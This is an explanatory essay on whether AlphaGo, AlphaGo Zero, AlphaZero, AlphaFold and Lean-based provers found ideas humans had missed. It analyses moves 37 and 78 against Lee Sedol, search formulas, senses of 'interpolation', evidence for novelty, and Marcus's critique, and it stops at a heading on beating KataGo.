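# AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Lean-based theorem provers: did machine learning find what humans had not?

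## What would count as finding something humans had not

AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the theorem provers that work with the proof assistant Lean are machine-learning systems. They learn from examples or practice, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote. People often cite them as proof that such systems can find solutions humans had missed. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), the head of the laboratory that built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind, credits AlphaGo with the ability to "go beyond mimicking human experts and find entirely new strategies". The opposite belief was common until recently. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, quotes the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, who recalls that a year earlier people suspected language models could never get beyond their training data.

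AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without learning from human games.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). DeepMind then published predictions for some 200 million proteins.

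Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Provers such as DeepMind's AlphaProof write their proofs in it. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Later systems have moved on to research problems.

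### Learning from examples, from reward and by search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, which might represent the stones on a board, a protein sequence or an unfinished proof, and computes an output, such as a probability for each possible next move. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network does well on the examples, which are its training data, and often on cases outside them. The parameters are not a list of the examples, so it is hard to tell whether a given answer comes from something like memory or from a general rule.

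In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn that training a network only to copy experts may limit its performance. Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answer with a reward. The system tries actions and receives a score for success, and training makes the successful actions more probable. Nobody needs to know the best move in advance, as long as a person or program can recognise a win. Go and formal proof suit this method well because success can be checked automatically, using the rules of the game or the Lean checker. AlphaFold was instead trained mainly to match structures determined in the laboratory.

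Search is a separate way of getting past the examples. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, so no program can examine them all. A policy network narrows the field by giving each move a prior probability, meaning its probability before any search. Tree search then tries out sequences of moves, and a value network estimates how likely each resulting position is to lead to a win. At each point AlphaGo Zero's search follows the move with the highest total

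Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation so far of the positions reached through that move, P is the prior probability, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The bonus U favours moves that the network ranks high, but it shrinks with every try.

In a simplified case, the constant of proportionality is 1, evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), and an untried move starts with an average of zero. The network gives one move a prior of 0.60 and another a prior of 0.03. The search begins with the first move, but the positions that follow average −0.1. After four tries, the first move's total is −0.1 + 0.60/5, or 0.02. The untried move's total is 0.03, so the search switches to it. If the positions there average +0.4, the second move's total rises well above the first's and the search keeps returning to it. The program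 may well end up playing a move to which the network alone gave a 3% probability.

The gain from search can be very large. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength with search, and at 3,055 without it, when the network always played its top-ranked move. (A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four.) Proof search works the same way, with proof steps in place of moves. A step that the network ranks low can still be a good choice if what remains to be proved after it turns out to be easy. This doesn't guarantee novelty, because a step to which the network assigns a low probability may be routine to a specialist.

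### Three senses of "interpolation"

Sceptics often say that a trained network merely interpolates. "Interpolate" has at least three meanings, and an answer can be interpolation in one sense but not in another.

In the geometric meaning, each training example is a point whose coordinates are its input numbers. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new case as interpolation if it falls inside the hull or on its edge, a test that new cases almost never pass once the data have more than a hundred dimensions. (They also warn against a confusion with the "interpolation regime", a term for models that fit their training data with no error at all.)

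A second meaning is resemblance, where the new case is close to a known one, whether or not it lies between known cases. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the last layer before the output in typical networks and found that accuracy tracked closeness to the training set better than it tracked membership of the training set's convex hull.

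The third meaning concerns methods, regardless of how far apart the cases are. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, has this meaning in mind when he describes current language models as recombining and searching over a learned library of existing moves. He conjectures this from the pattern of results so far.

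Suppose a program has seen only the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 10. The number 6 lies between known cases but is not close to any of them. The number 10.1 lies outside the range but is close to 10. The number 1,000 is outside the range and far from every known case, but a program that multiplies it by itself uses the method behind all four examples. Only that answer is certain to be right, even though 1,000 is the farthest of the three numbers from the data.

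The same split appears in practice. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a model may do better just outside the hull than in a sparse region inside it, although cases outside are usually harder. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) finds that classifying the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is extrapolation in the geometric sense, but that the images lie outside the hull by only about 27 per cent of its diameter.

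In Go and mathematics, what matters most is whether a result reuses known methods. New positions are common in Go, and the right reply to one may be a move every amateur knows. For AlphaFold, resemblance to the training data matters much more, because a new protein may be closely related to one whose structure the system was trained on.

### A scale with four steps

A result can be called "new" whether it differs a little or a lot from earlier work. A four-step scale makes the degree of difference easier to state. The examples are invented, and all involve a program that plans courier routes in one town.

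| Step | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Giving back a solution that was already in the training data or the literature | The program prints a route from last year's logbook. |
| Recombination | Reaching a new result by joining methods that each existed before | It joins the first half of one courier's route to another courier's ferry crossing. |
| Departure from human practice | A choice that experts could have made but had dismissed or habitually ignored | It uses an alley that every courier knows and avoids as too slow, and the alley proves faster. |
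| New concept | An idea or construction that is not assembled from known ones | Everyone has taken for granted that one courier carries a parcel all the way. The program has couriers meet and swap parcels. |

Retrieving a forgotten answer can save a researcher months, so the steps are not a ranking of usefulness. They can also overlap, because a choice that experts had dismissed may work only in combination with another known method. The usual candidate for a departure from human practice is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which commentators at first took for a mistake.

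The hardest line to draw is between recombination and a new concept, because almost any invention can be broken down into old ideas. The courier swap, for example, could be described as just meeting and handing something over. Gangloff's historical cases suggest a better test, which is whether the problem already describes the kind of object that would answer it. In 1936 Alan Turing turned the practice of a human clerk calculating from a rulebook into a mathematical object. Évariste Galois attached to each polynomial equation a group of permutations of its roots, which turned the question of which equations have solutions in radicals into a question about groups. Neither problem described the kind of object that would answer it. Gangloff argues that search programs such as DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, by contrast, look for a better example of a kind that the problem statement already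 names. Hassabis similarly holds that a new strategy within Go falls short of true invention, which would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go.

Other authors use different criteria, which affects what their verdicts mean. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined arguments from 38 of the 372 problem families in OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written mathematics. Xie grades a device as "new" if a search finds no precedent for it, "even though its parts are classical". Some devices that pass this test would count only as recombination in the table above.

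In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used an AI model to sort 540 submissions by other models to machine-learning research tasks into "tuned", "composed", "modified" and "invented". None was "invented". Human experts who attempted the same tasks produced no "invented" submissions either; 20 per cent of theirs were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. Most expert work is not inventive in this sense, so the lack of "invented" submissions from machines is weak evidence of a defect specific to them.

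### Evidence for placing a result

A Lean check establishes that a proof is correct, but as *Beyond Correctness* (2026) observes, a correct proof need not be new. Evidence that the proof is new has to come from somewhere else.

Expert judgement is the most direct source of evidence, because a specialist can say whether an idea is familiar and whether colleagues had considered and rejected it. When an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, the mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). His praise does not by itself establish which step the proof belongs on. Experts also disagree, even about whether a proof is correct, which is a plainer matter than whether it is original. Feng, Trinh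 and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that four mathematicians judged one AI proof correct, a fifth judged it incorrect, and debate did not settle the point.

Searching written records can show that a result people believe is new had already been found. On Christmas Day 2025, two enthusiasts announced that a language model had been the first to solve Erdős problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues ran a DeepMind system on 700 problems that a public database listed as open, and at one point believed that nine of its solutions were new. After further searches and advice from outside experts, they reduced that number to four.

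The choice of record also matters. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, leaves out much of the published literature, so a theorem's absence from it is weak evidence that the theorem is new. The large archives of professional Go games contain the moves players made, but not those they considered and rejected. Searching a record can therefore show that a result is old, but not that nobody had the idea before. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges this limit in discussing an AI solution, although a determined search had found no predecessor.

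Another approach is to test the system on cases unlike its training data. Hassabis proposes training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests the same experiment with mathematics up to a chosen date. First Proof is a more modest version that already exists, with problems that eleven mathematicians contributed from their own unpublished research. The team tried the problems on language models beforehand to check that no answers were in the training data, yet Scientific American reported that a solution to one of them soon turned up online. But nobody can be sure what a huge body of training data leaves out, or how different a case must be to count as unlike the rest.

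The last kind of evidence is a trace of how the system reached its result: the documents it opened, the reasoning it wrote down, and the moves its search tried. Feng and colleagues read their system's reasoning logs for four solutions that turned out to have earlier human counterparts, and found no sign of copying. They could not rule out "subconscious plagiarism", their term for the danger that the system had absorbed the answers during training, because a trace covers only what a system did while it worked on the problem.

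That difficulty largely does not apply to AlphaGo Zero. Its training started from random play and included no human games, so it could not have copied from game records when it arrived at corner sequences that professionals had used for years.

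## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: moves 37 and 78

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 preceded AlphaGo Zero and began by copying human players, which makes its most famous move, move 37 of the second game, harder to explain. DeepMind estimated that a human would have played it about one time in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which had the same estimated probability.

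### The rules, and why exhaustive search fails

Players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a stone or a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player can also lose by resigning. Black goes first, so White receives a few points in compensation (7.5 in the Seoul match).

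A program could in principle play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end. Practical Ethics' *a sad victory* (2019) gives about 200 possible moves for a typical Go position, compared with about 20 in chess. With 200 options a turn, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 10<sup>23</sup> sequences, and a full game can run to more than 200 moves.

Chess programs got around this problem by stopping after some number of moves and estimating who was ahead, largely by counting the pieces. Counting works less well in Go, because every stone has the same nominal value and its real worth depends on how it will work with stones elsewhere on the board, perhaps a hundred moves later. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess", a remark that *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes.

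Go programs improved sharply after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out sample games from a position and averages the results. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that the method seemed strange to researchers of his generation because it deliberately left moves out. They had learned that a program must try every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. With the new method, Go programs reached the level of strong amateurs and then stalled. According to Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, experts thought it would take at least another ten years for a program to beat a top professional.

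### How the 2016 program chose its moves

DeepMind described AlphaGo in the journal *Nature* in January 2016. It first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games between strong players, many of them amateurs. Training raised the probability the network gave to the move the human had chosen. Silver and Hassabis report that the network ended up predicting the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with a previous record of 44 per cent. At this stage it had learned which moves strong players tend to make, whether or not those moves were the best ones.

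A copy of this network then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself. Shaheen, Badr and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games*, give the rule for adjusting its parameters, written ρ, after each game:

Δρ ∝ z ∇ log p(a|s).

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move a that it played in position s. The gradient, ∇ log p(a|s), is the direction of change that makes this move more probable. The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so each game makes the winner's moves a little more likely and the loser's a little less likely, whether or not a particular move affected the result. Over many games, good moves turn up more often on the winning side, and the errors average out. The improved network beat the original in 80 per cent of their games. Without any search, it also won 85 per cent of its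 games against Pachi, a strong program that used search.

The third network, the value network, estimated a game's result on a scale from −1 to +1. Training it on complete games failed at first because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million separate positions by self-play and trained the network on them to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the actual result.

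AlphaGo's search worked better in real games when it was guided by the policy network that imitated humans than by the stronger network trained through self-play. Shaheen and colleagues think the likely reason is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated the other network on a single best one. What AlphaGo learned from human games therefore mainly affected which moves it searched first, while its evaluation of the resulting positions came largely from self-play.

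The search itself ran as a long series of tries. Each try started from the current position and went down the tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest Q + U, as AlphaGo Zero later did. When it reached a position at the edge of the tree, called a leaf, the program evaluated it in two ways. The value network gave an estimate, v. A fast, crude policy also played the game out to the end, and this playout gave a result, z. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a survey of the method, gives the combined evaluation as

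V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

where λ sets the weight of the playout. With λ at 0.5, for example, a leaf that the value network puts at +0.2 but whose playout ends in a loss gets (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × −1), or −0.4. One playout is very noisy evidence, but thousands of them even out. The program then went back up the path it had taken, adding one to the count of tries for each move on it and updating each average.

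### How a very unlikely move can win the search

The short form of the bonus, P / (1 + N), omits a factor of the square root of T, where T is the total number of tries the search has made from the position. This factor matters for improbable moves because it makes a neglected move's bonus rise slowly for as long as the search continues.

This example uses invented numbers and only two moves, and the bonus is exactly P × √T / (1 + N). The favoured move has a prior of 0.5, and the positions after it average +0.02, which is almost even. The unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, and its average counts as zero until it is tried.

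| Tries so far, all on the favoured move | Total for the favoured move | Total for the unlikely move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0695 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0250 | 0.0100 |
| 50,000 | 0.0222 | 0.0224 |

After about 50,000 tries, the unlikely move's total slightly exceeds the favourite's, and the search tries it for the first time. Suppose the resulting position evaluates at +0.30. The move's total rises to about 0.31, against 0.02 for the favourite, and nearly every later try goes to it. If its average stays high as the search examines the opponent's best replies, it will become the most-visited move after roughly another 50,000 tries, and AlphaGo plays the most-visited move.

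The search takes longer to reach an unlikely move when the alternatives score better. If the favoured move had averaged +0.30 instead of +0.02, the search would have taken about nine million tries to reach the unlikely one.

### Move 37

Before the match in Seoul, AlphaGo had won all but one of 500 games against other programs and had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee had studied the Fan Hui games and seen inaccuracies in them. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, his only doubt was whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He could not know how much the program had improved since those games. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March and played Black in the second the next day.

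AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the side towards the centre. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line from the edge. The opponent then has to crawl along close to the edge for a little territory, while the attacker builds strength facing the centre. AlphaGo played one line higher, placing its stone on the fifth line against Lee's stone on the fourth. An opponent who answers by pushing along the fourth line gains three points of territory under each new stone, compared with two on the third line, and players had long thought that was too much to give away. According to Go Magic, the move seemed to hand Lee the territory that a shoulder hit is meant to limit. The stone later helped connect distant parts of the board and supported several weak groups at once.

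Lee was out of the room on a smoking break when Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones, played move 37. Lee looked puzzled when he returned, according to Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?*. The commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move and that it was known to be bad, and finally conceded that it worked, according to *what was so great about move 37*. Lee told the press conference after the game that he was "speechless", as the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported. In a later comment quoted in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, he said "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" and explained that he had thought of the program as a machine that calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind.

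Fan Hui gave his fullest verdict six months later, after analysing all five games with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two of China's leading professionals. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*, quotes him describing the program as "unconstrained by human biases". That description fits AlphaGo Zero better; it is too strong for the 2016 version, whose search started with moves suggested by a network trained on human games.

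### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Google wrote after the match that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". In AlphaGo, an estimate of that kind comes from the policy network trained on human games and serves as the prior, P, in the selection rule. The figure did not come from a survey of players or a count of how often professionals had played the move in similar positions, although Hurley describes it as the share of human players who would have chosen the move. It is also not the chance that AlphaGo itself would play the move, which depended on the search as well.

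With 36 stones already played, about 325 points were open, and the network rated move 37 roughly thirty times less likely than a random choice among them would. Most open points on a Go board look absurd to a strong player, so many moves would get a tiny probability, and nearly all of them deserve it. Move 37 was remarkable because the search ranked it first despite its low probability.

The figure is also rough. A network trained to predict common choices has few examples for learning whether a rare move's probability should be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000. Many of the games came from strong amateurs, so the network is an imperfect guide to what a player of Lee's level might consider.

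### Was it the best move, and did it decide the game?

A surprising move that wins could still be a mistake that the opponent failed to punish. Later Go engines can check this because they are much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with the free engine KataGo, which recommended making one other exchange of moves first and then playing the same shoulder hit. So AlphaGo's timing may have been slightly off, but the idea was sound.

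Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second AlphaGo, trained separately, might not have played the move, even with the same human games, because training includes several random steps. But KataGo, a different program, chose the same point three years later, which suggests that the move was strong in that position and not just an accident of one training run.

The claim that the move decided the game has weaker support. Hassabis calls it decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But Lee said at the press conference that he had not felt ahead at any point, "from the very beginning of the game". If he was right, AlphaGo might have won with an ordinary move too. KataGo's choice shows that move 37 was good, but showing that it was decisive would require knowing how much worse the next-best move was.

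Whether anyone had played such a move before depends on how closely the earlier move must match. Club players learn the shoulder hit as a standard technique. Go Magic says that no textbook suggested playing it on the fifth line and that no professional would have chosen it here. This is an experienced player's judgement, which is weaker evidence than a search of the game records, and there may be occasional earlier examples in other positions. The case for the move's originality rests on professionals having regarded a fifth-line shoulder hit as bad in positions like this one, which the commentators' reactions directly support.

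### Move 78

AlphaGo also won the third game, which settled the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, Lee had White. He took territory around the edges while AlphaGo built a large framework of stones that threatened to enclose the middle, then invaded the framework late. Garlock reported that Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the highest rank) who co-hosted DeepMind's English commentary, said Lee had been trying this plan since the second game and that it had finally worked.

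The invasion depended on move 78, a wedge (a stone played directly between two of the opponent's). Google gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as move 37. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but its evaluation did not show this at first. WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's output was about 70 per cent at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". AlphaGo did not recover, and resigned. David Silver, who led the research, cancelled the team's plans for the next day so that they could look for a bug. They found none, and his colleague Ioannis Antonoglou later told Hurley that the bug was Lee's ingenuity.

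Gu Li called the wedge divine, and the name "God's Touch" stuck, but the move did not work against the best reply. On the day of the game, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a discussion among Go players, noted that two commentators for the American Go Association could not make it succeed if Black answered correctly. One contributor argued that AlphaGo should have replied at L10 instead of K10. Go Magic reports that analysis with modern engines supports these doubts and shows Black still comfortably ahead after the wedge. Lee may well have had nothing better, though. He was about ten points behind, and his best practical chance was a complicated move that his opponent could easily answer wrongly.

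The players in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* also discussed why the program went wrong. One suggested that the low prior was to blame. AlphaGo can reuse search from earlier turns, but it would have searched such an improbable reply only a little, so it had little to reuse when Lee played it. Another pointed out that the evaluation stayed high for eight more moves, so searching longer at move 79 would probably not have helped.

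The second argument is stronger for the wedge itself. Once the stone was on the board, its prior no longer mattered, and AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so searching for an answer. But low priors could still have kept the search from exploring Lee's best follow-up moves deeper in the tree. The evaluation also had to be wrong for AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning to stay so high. The value network was trained on self-play games, and if such wedges were rare in those games, its training included few of the positions that followed them.

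This helps to explain how AlphaGo could find move 37 but miss the danger in move 78. AlphaGo chose move 37 from the position on the board, where every try in its search began. Before Lee played move 78, that wedge was one of many possible replies several moves down the tree, where each position received only a small share of the tries. AlphaGo could therefore find an unusual move of its own more easily than it could foresee one by its opponent.

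An Younggil, a professional who watched the game, said he had not seen L10 either, although an amateur in the discussion called that kind of reply his first instinct. After move 37, it had also become harder to tell AlphaGo's mistakes from its insights. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that an odd move early in the fifth game looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. The match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls it a clear mistake, which Redmond thought had lost AlphaGo about five points. AlphaGo still won that game, and the match 4–1.

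### Move 37 on the four-step scale

Move 37 departed from human practice by playing a familiar technique one line higher on the board. Any professional could have played it, but professionals had learned that the higher version gives away too much. A year later, the professional player Zhou Ruiyang told Google DeepMind (2017) that, after AlphaGo's games, "no move is impossible to play anymore".

Retrieval does not explain the move well, because a program that only reproduced what was in its human games would have played one of the moves the policy network ranked high. Hurley quotes Silver as saying, in a documentary about the match, that AlphaGo "went beyond its human guide". Given the selection rule, that is almost literally true, since the guide was the prior and the search overrode it.

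Move 37 can more plausibly be called recombination, since the shoulder hit and the aim of connecting weak groups across the board were both old. But nearly every good move in Go combines known techniques and aims, so that label would not distinguish move 37 from the moves before and after it. The professionals objected to the height of the stone, and later analysis supports AlphaGo on that point.

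Players could immediately name move 37 as a shoulder hit, an established term in Go, even while they thought it was wrong. They had to revise their estimate of when a high shoulder hit is worth the territory it concedes, but that revision does not amount to a new concept.

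## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: playing without human games

The program that played Move 37 had first learned from human games which moves to consider. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games. It started with the rules of Go and a network with random parameters, and played against itself for three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

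### One network, trained to match its own search

AlphaGo Zero merges the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs. Its input is the last eight board positions and whose turn it is. One output, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing. The other, v, estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). DeepMind also dropped the fast playouts, so v alone evaluates the positions the search reaches.

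During training, the program runs a search of 1,600 tries before every move, using the selection rule described earlier. The share of tries each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π. The search corrects many of the network's misjudgements, so π is usually a better guide than p. The network can therefore learn from π as a separate target in each position, whereas the 2016 self-play rule depended only on who won.

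Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result, with z again +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for it, and sums the products. With the minus sign in front, this sum is smallest when p equals π. The last term is a small constant, c, times the sum of the squared parameters; Silver and colleagues set c at 0.0001. This term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games.

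In an invented example, a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Out of 1,600 tries, the search chooses the first move 320 times, the second 1,120 times and the third 160 times, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second term of the loss is about 1.18, and it would fall to about 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the network also estimated v as +0.3 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69. Training therefore moves probability from the first move to the second and lowers the estimate for the position.

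The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets, and the cycle repeats. The network also trains on the result of each game, which the rules determine. Without those results, the network and the search could reinforce each other's evaluations even if they had nothing to do with winning.

A program that learns only from its own games could also keep playing the same moves and never discover better ones. To prevent this, DeepMind had it pick each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search had tried each option. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try even a move with a very low prior.

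### Training length and results

The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had played Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours beat it 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and the older version ran on 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had previously won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

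DeepMind redesigned the network as well as removing the human games, so the 100–0 score does not show how much removing the games helped. In separate tests, a newer network layout added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method but started from human games. However, it also kept hand-written input features and playouts, so the human games were not the only difference.

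### Worse at predicting professionals, better at Go

For a more direct test, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from an online server. They then measured how often each network's top-ranked move matched the professional's move in a set of professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network matched in 54.3 per cent of positions and the self-play network in 49.0 per cent. Yet the self-play program had beaten the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

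So a network can become better at Go while staying worse at predicting experts' moves. This would be very unlikely if professionals always played the best move. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

A network trained without human games still picked the professional's move about half the time, out of hundreds of legal ones. The larger network, trained for 40 days, matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3 per cent, so the program did not move steadily further from human play as it grew stronger. Some of the disagreements must also be between moves of about equal value. According to the paper's table, the self-play network predicted the winners of professional games with a smaller error than the human-trained one (0.177 against 0.207), which is consistent with the match results. A sentence in the paper's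 text, however, has the two networks the other way round.

### Corner sequences: rediscovered, dropped and new

Go players have worked out hundreds of standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. Joseki are a good test because the human record of them is so full. Silver and colleagues tracked when each of five common joseki first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, and it found all five. These include the small avalanche, the "attach and draw back" and two kinds of pincer, in which a player hems in an opponent's stone from the side.

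The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. After ten hours, it most often played a weak one. After 47 hours, it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion that is also common among professionals. In a 3-3 invasion, a player takes the corner by placing a stone on the third line from both edges. AlphaGo Zero later dropped this form in favour of a variation that the paper lists among "previously unknown" joseki.

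The program learned Go in partly the same order as people do. After three hours of training, its games were mostly about capturing stones, like a beginner's, and by 19 hours they showed a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. But it mastered ladders very late, though beginners learn them in their first lessons. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens capture on every move, and it can run diagonally across the whole board. The network's design may explain the delay, because each layer combined information only from neighbouring points, and a ladder can depend on a stone at the other end of the board.

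Since AlphaGo Zero had no game records to copy, the five rediscovered joseki suggest that professionals had found sequences that the rules of Go favour, and not just local customs. Any professional could have played the new variations, but no one had made them standard. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues from examples in Go and elsewhere that systems trained on reward can "invent new knowledge". That is fair if a better sequence of moves counts as knowledge, though Go players were already looking for new joseki.

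### AlphaZero: chess and shogi

In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The program, AlphaZero, learned each game separately, starting from its rules. According to Hassabis, it mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialised programs of the time, including Stockfish.

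Go programs had only just overtaken professionals, so any good new idea in Go was likely to be new to everyone. Chess players, by contrast, had already analysed their game for years with engines stronger than themselves. Hassabis says AlphaZero still came up with "interesting new strategies" in chess, and grandmasters later studied some of the underlying concepts. If he is right, AlphaZero found ideas that both people and earlier programs had missed.

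### How much did people build in?

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The scientific paper described the method's starting point as *tabula rasa*, a blank slate. Marcus (2018) objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that it was far from blank.

Marcus, a psychologist, treats what any mind or machine can do as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero had the following from the start:

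- the rules of Go, which the search used to work out the position after each move and to score finished games
- an input laid out as a 19-by-19 grid
- convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every point, so that a shape learned in one corner also counts in the others
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing, which gave the network eight versions of every training position
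- tree search itself, which people designed and the program did not learn.

DeepMind had to leave out the rotations and reflections for chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Marcus points out that this decision, too, came from people who knew the games.

He also compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no rules or tree search built in. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried that program on Go and did not report its failure. His main inference doesn't depend on this guess. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search, so much of its strength came from a part it had not learned.

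At a debate in October 2017, Marcus listed ten things that an intelligent machine might need to have built in, such as causality and a way to represent objects. He reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered that none of them had to be. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports a similar view from Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who wrote a commentary on AlphaGo Zero. Singh concluded from the program's result that a program trained by reward can become far stronger than one that depends on what experts know.

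The later history of Go programs partly supports each side. David Wu wrote KataGo, the free engine whose analysis supported move 37, and it learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that DeepMind deliberately left out improvements specific to Go, to show how well learning worked without them. That supports DeepMind's description of its aims. But Wu added some to KataGo, including a way for a single layer to combine information from the whole board. He tried this because Go players know that a fight in one corner can depend on another. KataGo became much stronger for the same amount of computing, as Marcus would expect.

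Marcus's list has little bearing on the narrower question of who found the new joseki, because nothing in it ranks one legal move above another. The rules define a win, the symmetries make eight versions of a position equivalent, and the search compares moves using evaluations that the network has learned. The preference for a new corner variation therefore came from the self-play games, although people designed the process that produced them.

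Marcus's doubts about scope are harder to dismiss. He notes that the method had been shown to work only on two-player games with exact rules and no hidden information, and that AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch for a different board size. KataGo's record on small boards is mixed. People had been trying to solve the 7-by-7 game since at least the 1990s. KataGo confirmed many of their lines and found a surprising move, deep in one variation, that seems to gain Black an extra point under Japanese rules. Wu calls this strong analysis, not proof. On the 9-by-9 board, KataGo kept refuting its own recommendations, and Wu had to train a special version for several months.

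### How a weak player can beat KataGo
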